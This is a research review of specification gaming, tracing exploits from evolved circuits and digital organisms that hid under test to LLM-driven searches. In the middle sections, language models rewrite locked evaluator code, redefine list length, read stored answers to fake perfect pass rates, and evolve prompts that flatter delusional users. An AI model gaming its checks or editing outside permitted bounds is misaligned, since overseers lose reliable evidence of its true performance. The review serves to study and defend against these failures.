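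Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to study how neural networks learn a new task without forgetting earlier ones. Each simulated agent met several kinds of food, some edible and some poisonous, and received a reward or punishment after eating. The researchers changed which foods were poisonous in every generation, so agents had to learn which to avoid during their lifetimes.

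Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. They seemed to identify poison without detecting what was in front of them. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by refusing the next item if the last one was good and eating it if the last one was bad. This strategy stopped working once the researchers randomised the order.

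The experimenters had randomised what counted as poison but left a regularity in a feature they weren't thinking about. Maths problems that all have whole-number answers contain the same kind of regularity.

Physical equipment has unintended regularities too. Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish two electrical signals by frequency. After 5,000 generations he had a perfect one, but it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and depended on quirks of that chip. Some of its components were not connected to the main circuit, but disabling them reduced performance, apparently because they affected the rest electromagnetically. Selection never penalised these dependencies because every circuit was tested on one chip in one room. Scoring each circuit on several chips at several temperatures would have penalised them.

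Krakovna's list also includes a genetic algorithm that was supposed to configure a circuit into an oscillator, which generates a regular signal. The algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

### The candidate behaves differently under test

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves and compete for space in a computer. An organism that performs certain calculations gets to run its code faster, and therefore replicates faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms withstand harmful mutations, without the complication of organisms that were simply getting faster. He therefore added a test:

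1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused.
2. It placed the mutant in an isolated environment and measured how fast it replicated.
3. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant returned to the population.

Replication rates stayed level for a while and then started to rise, which should have been impossible. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. They looked dead in the test, and since a dead organism doesn't replicate faster than its parent, the system returned them to the population, where they replicated quickly.

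Selection required only a mutation that made replication depend on the inputs, not an organism that understood it was in a test. Lineages with such a mutation could accumulate speed improvements, while the test removed the improved members of every other lineage.

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the normal one. Organisms could no longer identify the test, but replication rates kept rising. The new organisms performed the useful calculations only some of the time. One that performed a calculation 90% of the time would reveal its speed in nine tests out of ten, while one that performed it half the time had an even chance of passing and, if it passed, kept its advantage.

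Ofria solved the problem by dropping the separate test and tracking replication rates along each line of descent, which measured replication where it affected the population. As the experiment ran, he removed any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors. Randomising the inputs had hidden the test, but the test still relied on a brief sample of each organism's behaviour.

### The simulator has faults

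A physics simulator advances time in small steps. Sims's first one used the Euler method, which treats speed as constant within each step. This is nearly right for slow movements and increasingly wrong for fast ones. A weight on a spring is the standard illustration. At each step the Euler method multiplies the weight's energy by

1 + (ωΔt)²,

where Δt is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight oscillates. A real spring creates no energy, so the factor should be 1. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy rises by 1% over 100 steps. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, it rises by 170%.

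Some of Sims's swimming creatures exploited errors of this type by twitching small body parts very quickly. The accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a related problem with soft robots built out of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. A part moving down at one metre per second could go a millimetre below the ground before the simulator detected contact if steps lasted a thousandth of a second, but 10 cm if they lasted a tenth of a second. The simulator then pushed the robot upward, which added energy. The robots evolved to have only a few cells and vibrated across the floor. The researchers set a larger minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed the rule for time steps.

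In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He couldn't find a mistake in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The evolved controllers applied a force that would have been disastrous in a real landing, but the number was too large for the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, as a three-digit counter goes from 999 to 000. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, and so a perfect score.

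William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the football-shaped buckyball molecule. They computed fitness with a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to forbid this and ran the search again, but the new low-energy results violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

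The physicists' model had presumably worked for the arrangements that physicists normally consider. An evolutionary search also tries arrangements that no physicist would, and it keeps the ones for which the model outputs extreme values, so a model that is accurate in ordinary use can still be a poor fitness function.

Several other searches found faults in game or physics software:

| Task | Fault | What scored well |
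|---|---|---|
| Make a virtual creature jump (Sims) | An error when two corners of its body touched in a certain way | Hitting itself, which threw it into the air |
| Get robots around walls in the video game NERO | A little-known bug in the game engine | A wiggle that carried them up vertical walls |
| Keep a creature on the ceiling | A bug in the physics engine | Snapping out of bounds |
| Score points in the Atari game Q*bert | A certain route through the first level failed to start the next one | Wandering while points accumulated, for nearly a million instead of the previous record of about 24,000 |

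These cases are relevant to prompts even though prompts don't run in a physics simulator. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is the designer's false assumption about the environment, not the bug itself. Designers often make such assumptions without noticing, and optimisation can exploit them. A program that extracts a model's final answer and compares it with a key also relies on assumptions, for example about where the answer appears.

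### Unexpected solutions that were valid

A suspiciously good score can come from a valid solution. Babak Hodjat's team evolved rules for a multiplexer, a device that selects one of several input signals and passes it on. Some solutions had fewer rules than the team thought the task required. The team suspected a bug in the fitness calculation, but when they tested a solution on every possible input, it was right every time. The rules could omit some conditions because they relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

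In both Hodjat's case and Feldt's, the search gave results that seemed too good, and an independent check distinguished the two cases. The multiplexer has a limited number of possible inputs, so the team could try them all. Most tasks for language models have no such limit, so a prompt that gets every test problem right may still fail on the next one.

Whether other cases count as exploits depends on what the designer would have accepted. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage. They first searched a simulation for the fastest way to walk with each combination of foot use, including one they assumed was impossible, in which no foot ever touched the ground. The search found a solution in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Like Krcah's falling poles, this met the literal terms of the task, but the researchers wanted as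 many different ways of moving as possible, and the robot did move.

Unexpected solutions can also be common simply because random variation produces them easily. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive toward a light. They expected a known design that steers with slight turns left and right, but many of the robots spun toward the light in loops. Watson and Ficici found that a very large part of the space of possible settings produced spinning, while the known design needed a delicate balance and occupied a tiny part. Spinning also worked better at high speed and coped better with differences between robots, so the easily found solution was a good one here. The same bias toward what random variation produces often, which Martin and colleagues measured in biomorphs, could equally lead a population to an easily found exploit.

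### How far the evidence goes

The accounts in the collection are more reliable than hearsay because the researchers who ran the experiments supplied them, Lehman and colleagues describe the collection as fact-checked, and many of the cases also appear in published papers. The accounts show that each of these mechanisms can occur, and they cover several kinds of candidate and several decades of work.

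The collected anecdotes don't establish how often evolving populations exploit their fitness functions. Researchers volunteered stories about results that had surprised them, and the organisers selected what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which the fitness function worked as intended. Lehman and colleagues say that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is probably the most common source of surprise in the field, but this is a comparison with other surprises, not a rate per experiment.

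Other pressures hide exploits. Papers usually report only the final, successful experiment, so a fitness function's earlier failures may go unreported. Some researchers may also look only at the score, whereas Krcah watched his creatures. The collection therefore can't show whether exploits are common or rare. It suggests surveying practitioners about how often they meet surprises, although the results would still depend on what people remember and choose to report.

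Krakovna's list is broader because it also covers reinforcement learning and other methods. It had around 60 examples in April 2020, and a later copy has 62. The list grows when people submit examples, so its length depends more on reporting than on how often exploits occur. It also overlaps with the collection. Fourteen of the 62 entries credit Lehman and colleagues, and at least three more describe cases that are also in the collection, namely Thompson's circuit and two exploits in Q*bert.

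The quality of the sources on the list varies. Many entries cite papers, but the one about a robot vacuum cleaner that drove backwards to avoid its bumper sensors cites a tweet. The entry about an evolved image classifier that used the images' locations on a hard drive to identify their labels cites a Hacker News comment. For Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic, the list cites a 1984 article rather than Lenat's own records.

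Even well-documented cases can have conflicting explanations. In the other Q*bert exploit, the player repeatedly lures an enemy off the edge of the platform and jumps off with it. Lehman and colleagues attribute the gain to a bug that keeps the game from counting the jump as a lost life. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra life. The two accounts agree about what the player did, so the behaviour is better supported than either explanation. But the repair would differ depending on whether the cause is a bug or the game's ordinary rules.

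Program repair is the only area here with evidence closer to a rate of exploitation, because researchers can check many patches against a fuller specification than the one the search used. One group did this for GenProg and three other repair tools, using test suites of varying quality, and found that the tools were significantly more likely to accept a spurious fix than to produce a real one. That result covers only the programs and tests in the experiment, and not all four tools were evolutionary. Still, it suggests that when tests are the only measure of success, passing them without fixing the bug can be the usual outcome.

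## Do searches driven by language models exploit their evaluators in the same ways?

In most of the older cases, random changes produced the candidates. Newer systems keep the evolutionary loop but use a language model to make the changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known example, and OpenEvolve is a similar open-source program. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function, and the language model proposes edits to high-scoring programs. Several of these searches have produced exploits, most of which closely resemble those in the older literature.

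### A compression method that kept everything

When a language model reads a text, it stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. For long texts, the cache can take up as much memory as the model itself. An eviction policy saves memory by choosing which tokens' entries to discard. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for better policies. Each candidate had one function that scored every token and another that returned a list of tokens to keep. The evaluator measured how well a model could still answer questions about the text.

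Two of four runs ended with policies that scored 95.6 while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache, almost the same as the 95.7 the model scored with its whole cache. The researchers found this suspicious, checked which tokens the policies kept, and found that both policies kept all of them.

The cause was a few characters missing from the code. Suppose a text has ten tokens and the policy may keep three. The original code reordered the ten token indices to put the three with the highest scores last, then took the last three. The language model's edit removed the step that took the last three, so the function returned all ten. The evaluator accepted the list without checking its length.

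This test is incomplete, like the sorting test that GenProg passed with an empty list. A full cache always contains what the model needs. In both cases, the evaluator checked the quality of the output but not its quantity.

The researchers then required each policy to return exactly the permitted number of distinct, valid token numbers. They restored the missing step in both policies and tested them again. The faulty evaluator had given both policies 95.6, but one now scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. ChunkKV, an existing handmade method, scored 69.2, so the first policy was about as good as current practice and the second was nearly useless. The new evaluator rejects a list of the wrong length instead of deducting points, so a program can't make up for the violation with high accuracy.

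The second exploit appeared in a run of 1,500 steps that took about three weeks. This time the function that selects tokens was outside the part of the file the search was supposed to edit. By step 1,073, the search had found a valid policy that scored 90.7, about half a point below the researchers' own best policy, while discarding 83% of the cache. At step 1,264, a program scoring 95.6 replaced it as the best. The language model had rewritten the locked function and removed the same step as before.

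Markers in the file showed which code was meant to be edited, and a comment explained them. But OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention the markers, and the code that applied the edits didn't reject changes outside them, so it's hard to call the edit deliberate rule-breaking. The closest older case is GenProg's deletion of target files, where a candidate also changed something the researchers had assumed was fixed.

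Poudel and colleagues propose enforcing the markers, mentioning them in the prompt, and checking the length of the output. They also recommend a model that reasons before it edits, because it should be more likely to stay within an unenforced boundary. They have no controlled comparison to support this, and other evidence suggests that a more capable model can make exploits more common.

### A list with a false length

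In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments. AlphaEvolve's candidates can't modify the evaluation function, but one participant reported that the system had invented its own type of list and "updated the meaning of length."

In Python, the language of these programs, a programmer can define a new type of list and choose what length it reports. If the evaluator counts the points in a geometric construction by checking the length of the candidate's list, it gets whatever number the candidate's code supplies. The evaluator itself is unchanged, but one of its measurements now relies on the candidate's code. Copying the items into an ordinary list before counting them would probably prevent this.

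AlphaEvolve's interface has a critique agent, a language model whose prompt describes exploits that the developers have seen before. It checks the user's setup before the search starts, and Bäuerle and colleagues found it effective at identifying common weaknesses. It can't inspect what the search finds later, and new exploits still appeared often during the searches. Participants usually ran a short trial, watched what it did, corrected the specification and started again.

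Changing the score to help the search can create new gaps between the score and the goal. One participant wanted to find a small set of hyperplanes (flat cuts through a high-dimensional shape) that together sliced every edge. The score gave no credit for near misses, so it couldn't guide the search toward a solution. Partial credit for slicing most of the edges would give the search some direction. But the participant warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case", so a search could keep raising its score without approaching a full solution. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for missed edges.

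The study describes reward hacking as a frequent failure but doesn't count how many of the 2,300 experiments it affected. The researchers, who also built the interface, drew on interviews, messages and system logs. These sources are good evidence that exploits are a practical problem for experts.

### Inspecting candidates before they reproduce

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) does measure how often candidates exploit their evaluator. Its system, Vesper, produces candidates with coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run code and correct errors before submitting a candidate. After the evaluator scores a candidate, a second agent reads its code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Flagged candidates can't become parents, which is meant to stop the descendants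 of one candidate with an inflated score from taking over the search.

The test task was to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a square with sides of length 1 and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, so the sum of their radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Without inspection, the stronger of two models produced candidates with scores above 10 billion.

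The researchers also varied whether agents could consult a database of earlier attempts. These are the best valid scores from two runs of each version:

| Model | Database | With inspection | Without inspection | Candidates flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 0% |
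| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 0% |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that inspection improved the stronger model's results, but their table doesn't support this. In one comparison, the best score was the same with and without inspection, and in the other it was lower with inspection. Inspection used part of a fixed token budget, so the search could generate fewer candidates. With only two runs per version, the small differences don't show that inspection does harm either. The runs do show that the search could find an excellent valid solution even when the possible parents included exploits with absurdly high scores.

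The comparison also had an advantage that most tasks lack, because the researchers knew that no real score could exceed 3. In the runs without inspection, they discarded every score above 3 before reporting the best one. A fake score of 2.7 would have been much harder to notice. Inspection is probably more useful where the limit is unknown, but this experiment doesn't test that.

The difference between the models is better supported. The inspecting agent used the weaker model, so it might have missed that model's exploits. But the weaker model also produced no impossible scores when inspection was off. At the stronger model's lower rate of 7.8%, about eight of the weaker model's 101 candidates would have been exploits.

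Capability may not be the whole explanation. The researchers also ran GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenEvolve, where it wrote each program in a single reply and couldn't explore the files. None of the approximately 1,500 candidates it produced there had an impossible score. In Vesper, the agents worked in a folder that contained the evaluation code. The two systems differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that exploits become more likely when a capable model can read the evaluator.

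Weaker models can find simpler exploits. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to write and revise machine learning programs. On difficult tasks, early models, especially small ones, shuffled the sample submission, a file that only illustrates the required format, and submitted it as their predictions. To find this exploit, a model only has to discover that a correctly formatted file earns some reward. The developers now use a language model to check each program before it runs, and any program it judges to be a hack gets a reward of −0.5.

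Another approach is to let programs change less of the evaluation, which avoids having to judge whether they are cheating. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) searched for faster ways to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy. Candidates could edit any of the training code, and some exploited the score by changing its core logic. The evaluator therefore inserts its own data, its own formula for measuring errors, and its own rules about which words the model may see. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents the search from discovering a better error formula.

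The false list length suggests that language models can find exploits that random mutation would almost never produce, because it takes several lines of code that work together. A random deletion could have produced the cache exploit, though, since that only required removing a few characters. None of these studies ran random mutation against the same evaluator, so they can't show how much more often a language model finds an exploit than random mutation does.

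### When the candidate is a prompt

A prompt affects the score only through the model that reads it. If that model has no tools, the prompt can exploit the evaluator only through the model's replies.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an exploit that worked through the format of the replies. One language model rated collections of code from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the first model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. The average gap between the two sets of ratings began at 0.96. The second model then replaced all the grading criteria with a placeholder, and the first model, with no criteria to apply, wrote prose that contained no ratings. The program that calculated the gap filled in a default rating of 3 for everything, the gap fell to 0.92, and the system promoted the placeholder prompt.

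For example, if the reference ratings are 2, 3 and 4, a judge that gives 4, 4 and 5 is off by 1.33 on average, while three default 3s are off by only 0.67.

The older parallel is the GenProg test that counted a crash as a pass. In both cases, the evaluator counted a failure to answer as an acceptable answer. Weimer advises asking whether an empty program could pass the test. The same check, scoring an empty prompt before starting the search, would have shown Wahi's team that it beat the real one.

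Wahi's team also used such loops on prompts for reviewing contracts and checking compliance with rules. In one case, every part of the search worked as intended, but a reference label was wrong. The optimiser made the prompt worse by deleting correct compliance rules so that the answers would match the label.

Agents with tools caused a different failure. Some got perfect scores by reading answers stored in their environment, and a measured pass rate of 100% corresponded to a true capability of 68%. As with the deleted target files, the remedy was to keep the answers where candidates couldn't reach them. Wahi also adds test cases that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

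A prompt can also exploit its evaluator without tools by containing answers to the questions used to score it. This is a risk because the optimiser reads failed cases while rewriting the prompt. In Wahi's system, a reviewing model checks whether a new example teaches a way of reasoning or just repeats a training case. The system also raises a warning when the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on held-out cases.

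These accounts come from a field report on small test sets, the largest with 100 cases, and the pass rates come from single runs. The report shows that evolved prompts can exploit their evaluators in ordinary work, where nobody planted a fault to be exploited, but it can't show how often this happens.

### Reading the exploit in the prompt

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested whether reading an evolved prompt can reveal an exploit. They ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards:

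- Half of a set of multiple-choice questions contained a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the model earned the reward only by giving that answer.
- Simulated users asked about delusional ideas. The model earned rewards for agreeing with users who trusted AI uncritically, but for sensible answers to sceptical users.
- The model had to link two words through common phrases and then list possible faults in its answer. A language model graded the whole reply, so admitting a fault could lower the score.

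Many of the evolved prompts explained the exploit openly. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph, 2026), an online post about the same work, reproduces one that sorts users into "The Skeptic" and "The Believer". The prompt instructs the model to debunk a sceptic's suspicion as a delusion or stress reaction, and to tell a believer that the suspicion is "objectively true".

The researchers also trained the same model on these tasks with reinforcement learning and examined its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. For replies that exploited the reward, they measured how often the evolved prompt or the chain of thought stated the exploit. Among models that exploited the reward often, the evolved prompts stated it more consistently than the chains of thought did on all three tasks.

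Two features of the experiment favoured prompts. First, Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits so simple that a model can carry them out without writing any reasoning. They expect prompts to have no such advantage for complex coding exploits, which often show up in the chain of thought. Second, most of the GEPA runs told the rewriting model to put reward-hacking strategies in the prompt, so it is unsurprising that the prompts contained them. A comparison without this instruction still favoured prompts.

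They added the instruction because the rewriting models seemed to avoid suggesting exploits, probably as a result of their safety training. Random mutation has no such bias. The bias may make prompt populations safer, but it also makes them less reliable for testing an evaluator, because a search may miss an exploit that the models avoided suggesting. On two of the three tasks, no evolved prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did.

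An exploit written as an instruction is easy to remove. When the researchers used a language model to delete the passages describing the exploit, exploitation fell and performance on the intended task rose. But they had told the model which exploit to look for, and a developer couldn't do that with an unknown exploit. In a few cases, the model deleted the main description but left text that still encouraged the behaviour indirectly.

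A readable prompt can reveal what the search added, but it also leaves out habits that the model already had. In an early version of the word game, the model rarely criticised its own answers even before the search began. Discouraging self-criticism was therefore unnecessary, and the evolved prompts didn't mention it.

The effects of readable words can also be hard to predict, as with the trivia that lowered GPT-5 Mini's maths score. Wahi's second paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), also distinguishes being able to inspect a prompt from being able to predict the behaviour it causes.

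Training the model's weights while its prompts evolve could weaken the benefit further. Methods like E-SPL do this, so the model could learn an exploit that remains after someone deletes it from the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll's experiments don't test this because they kept the weights fixed while GEPA rewrote the prompts.

### Prompt evolution compared with reinforcement learning

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared how well EvoPrompt and reinforcement learning find loopholes in rules. Of the 72 simulated rule systems they built, 32 reconstruct real regulations without the amendments that later closed known loopholes, 20 are synthetic systems with planted loopholes, and 20 retell the synthetic ones in fictional worlds.

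A language model reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan to score as highly as possible. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A simulator converts the plan into actions and calculates the outcome, and whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule against it. Each method could produce the same number of plans. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found, including a simple baseline that samples all its plans at once without learning from any of them:

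| Method | Real regulations | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Reinforcement learning did better than EvoPrompt on real regulations, and more of its strategies matched a known loophole (90.9% versus 78.7%). The two methods did almost equally well on the first strategy each discovered, so the gap opened later, as new rules closed the earlier loopholes. EvoPrompt did equally well on the synthetic systems and better on the fictional ones, where most of the opportunity lies in a few planted loopholes.

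A language model also rated EvoPrompt's strategies for real regulations as less feasible than those from reinforcement learning (1.9 versus 2.8 out of 4), but more severe. Liu and colleagues attribute this to invented details about how institutions work. EvoPrompt's loopholes also lasted less time when the researchers pooled all the new rules and applied them to every strategy.

The sampling baseline, like a neutral run, shows what the model finds without selection. On real regulations, it found as many loopholes as EvoPrompt did, and evolution clearly helped only on the synthetic systems. The real loopholes are public knowledge, so the model may have learned about some of them before the experiment.

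## What goes wrong when a person supplies the fitness?

Interactive evolution has a person judge the candidates when nobody can write a program to score them. A person would notice many of the absurd solutions that programs scored highly, such as the lens 20 metres thick. But people get tired, change their minds and can compare only a few candidates at a time.

### Searching for a target in someone's mind

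Takagi's survey describes interactive evolution as a search that links two spaces. The parameter space contains every setting the algorithm can vary, such as the position and brightness of the lamps in a computer-generated scene. The psychological space contains the user's impressions, including a target such as "cheerful". The user rates how close each scene comes to the target, and the algorithm uses the ratings to choose which settings to breed from, so nobody has to write down how lamp positions make a scene cheerful.

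Interactive evolution works best for people who can recognise a good result but can't make one. In one experiment that Takagi describes, people adjusted three lights to give a computer-generated woman a particular look, either by hand or through interactive evolution. Evolution significantly helped people with little or no design experience, but not experienced designers, who knew what they wanted and could set the lights directly.

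The most serious limit is user fatigue, which usually ends a run after 10 or 20 generations, so a method that only speeds up the search after that point has no value. The population also can't exceed the number of images that fit on a screen or, for sounds and films, the number a person can remember, because the user has to play them one after another. With 15 images and 20 generations, a run covers at most 300 candidates.

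Takagi explains that such short searches can still succeed because evolutionary algorithms tend to improve quickly in the early generations and the user doesn't need one exact answer. Outputs the user can't tell apart are equally good, so the optimum is an area rather than a point. Takagi's example is the next model of a family car, where many designs would give the right impression. A police likeness of a suspect is harder because only one face is correct.

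Ratings are also coarse and unstable. Few people can say whether an image deserves 62 or 63 points out of 100, and trying to decide is tiring. What the user wants can change during a session, and even when it doesn't, they can rate the same image differently at different times.

### Asking the person for less

The simplest remedy is a rating scale with five or seven levels instead of 100. Takagi reports that this significantly reduced fatigue in tests with people. A coarse scale loses information, but in simulations the loss became significant only after several tens or hundreds of generations, and a real user would have stopped by then.

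Pairwise choice is easier still, since the user only picks the better of two candidates. A knockout tournament among 16 candidates takes 15 comparisons. It identifies the winner but ranks the rest unreliably, because the second-best candidate may meet the best in the first round. Takagi (2008) points out in *New Types of IEC Applications and Latest Research on Reducing User Fatigue* that pairwise choice makes each judgement easier without reducing the number of comparisons. In a study that supports this, people fitting hearing aids by pairwise choice needed about as many generations as with ordinary ratings, but said that comparing candidates was easier.

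Another approach is to estimate most of the ratings. Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, kept a population of 100 but displayed only nine candidates, from which the user picked one favourite. Each candidate was a string of 100 ones and zeros, and the goal was to get as many ones as possible. The algorithm gave every string a fitness of

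100 − (the number of positions where it differs from the favourite).

Suppose the favourite has 60 ones out of 100. Changing five of those ones to zeros makes a worse string, but it still scores 95. The perfect string, which is all ones, differs from the favourite in 40 positions and scores only 60. The estimate therefore measures similarity to the current favourite, and the search advances only because the user keeps choosing better favourites.

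It still worked fairly well. After 20 picks, the best displayed string had 70 ones on average, compared with about 50 in a random string. An ordinary interactive search reached almost the same average, but needed 200 ratings (10 candidates in each of 20 generations). Letting the algorithm run for five generations between picks raised the average to 76.

Quiroz and colleagues describe this as a tenfold reduction in feedback. The user would still have to look at nine candidates 20 times, or 180 in all, so this reduces decisions more than viewing. Their user was also simulated, by a program that always picked the displayed string with the most ones. Such results may not carry over to people. Takagi's survey describes a method that sorted candidates by predicted rating before displaying them. Its predictions did well in simulation, but tests with people found no significant reduction in fatigue.

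A user can also do more than rate. In a system for building a likeness of a face, users could lock a feature they thought was right, so that mutation and crossover no longer changed it. This let them indicate that the eyes were right even if the mouth was wrong, which an overall rating can't convey. Each step took 30% longer, but Takagi reports that the search converged fast enough to make up for this, and the final faces were significantly closer to the target. Other systems train a model to imitate the user and judge in their place.

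### Errors that don't cancel out

Takagi's survey reports that evolutionary search still works when judgements fluctuate. In simulations, adding fluctuations measured in real people's ratings had little influence on the search.

Quiroz and colleagues' experiment suggests that this depends on the size of the errors and on what the user sees. They added random noise to the number of ones that the simulated user perceived in each string. When the program displayed the nine candidates with the highest estimated fitness, noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered the average result from 70.0 to 68.1. A standard deviation of 2 lowered it to 63.8, and 5 lowered it to 61.1. A standard deviation of 5 is severe, since it equals that of the number of ones in random strings.

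Displaying nine random candidates gave a lower score without noise, 65.9, but the score was 66.3 when the noise had a standard deviation of 2. Quiroz and colleagues explain that the top candidates are all similar, so after a bad pick the next display offers little chance to correct it. A more varied display makes a bad pick easier to correct.

In all of these tests, the errors averaged out to zero, which systematic errors don't do. Suppose two prompts deserve scores of 6 and 5. A rater whose scores vary randomly by a point or two will sometimes prefer the worse prompt, but repeated ratings will favour the better one. If the rater instead always gives two extra points to confident answers, and only the worse prompt produces them, that prompt scores 7 and wins every time. More ratings from the same person only make the wrong result look more certain, and breeding from the winner spreads the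 confident style through the population. Takagi's result about fluctuation doesn't cover this bias, because the bias has become part of the fitness function.

In his 2008 paper, Takagi explains a systematic error in human ratings: users rate candidates relative to the others in the same generation. An image that gets 3 out of 5 in one generation may get 2 in the next because its competitors have improved. This does no harm if the algorithm compares only candidates from the same generation. If it keeps old scores, though, a mediocre candidate with a 4 from a weak generation can outrank a better one with a 3 from a strong generation.

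The remedy is to copy a candidate into the next generation and have the user rate it again. If its score falls from 3 to 2, for example, the program adds 1 to every score in the new generation. Errors in this correction accumulate over many generations, but models trained to predict a user's ratings still learned better from the corrected scores than from the raw scores.

A recent experiment with models in place of people shows how a consistent preference can survive added randomness. Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures, often starting from one that another user had published. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt version in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that accepts images as well as text, made the users' choices. Replacing a quarter of the model's actions with random ones made the collection of pictures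 more varied, and it covered a list of common objects about as well as before.

But the model kept returning to the same few published pictures as starting points. A measure of how evenly the family tree of pictures branches rose only from 0.235 to 0.249, compared with 0.363 for the human collection. It reached only 0.275 when every choice within a breeding session was random. The model still chose the starting pictures in these runs. When every decision was random, including that one, the measure rose to 0.540. The experiment shows that noise in one decision needn't remove a bias in another. It doesn't show that people have the same bias, and the human collection suggests that theirs was weaker or more varied.

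### What Picbreeder users found without looking for it

Picbreeder also produced the strongest evidence that people contribute something a fitness function can't easily replace. Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment* reports more than 1,000 users and almost 10,000 pictures over seven years. A small neural network draws each picture by computing the brightness of every point from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. The algorithm mutates the network, often by adding new parts, and the user picks from the 15 pictures that result without seeing the network.

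Kenneth Stanley, one of the site's creators, was breeding variants of an alien face when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and now looked like wheels. He soon had a recognisable car, though he hadn't been trying to make one. Lehman and colleagues report that this surprise gave him the idea for novelty search, an algorithm that works without an explicit goal.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, turned six pictures that Picbreeder users had already bred into explicit targets. They used the same algorithm and the same kind of network, but replaced the user with a program that scored resemblance to the finished picture. It compared the brightness at each point, and the change in brightness between neighbouring points, using the formula

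d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|),

where c is the candidate's value and t is the target's. A gap of 0.1 gives a difference of 0.39, and a gap of 0.5 gives 0.92. If E is the average of all these differences, the fitness is 1 − E². A run succeeded if the fitness exceeded 0.75, which requires an average difference below 0.5.

Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with a population of 150 instead of Picbreeder's 15:

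| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

An unsuccessful run produced about 4.5 million pictures, whereas the 74 generations behind the original Skull had involved only about 1,100. The score was still useful in a narrower search. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct network structure for the simplest target and let evolution adjust only its connection strengths, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, half of them within about 135 generations.

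They say this happens because a picture's ancestors often look nothing like it. The Skull, for example, descended from pictures that resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users kept each of these because they liked it, but a program selecting for resemblance to a skull would have discarded it. The researchers argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would reject such ancestors, called stepping stones, even more firmly.

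### Deception and novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive when following the fitness score is unlikely to lead a reasonable search to the goal. They compare it to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls their fingers apart. To escape, the person must first push their fingers together, which seems to make things worse. Deception differs from specification gaming because the designer's goal and the final score can both be correct while the scores for intermediate steps mislead the search.

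Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal while selecting parents. It rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones:

1. The designer chooses a description of behaviour. For a robot in a maze, this is the place where it ends up.
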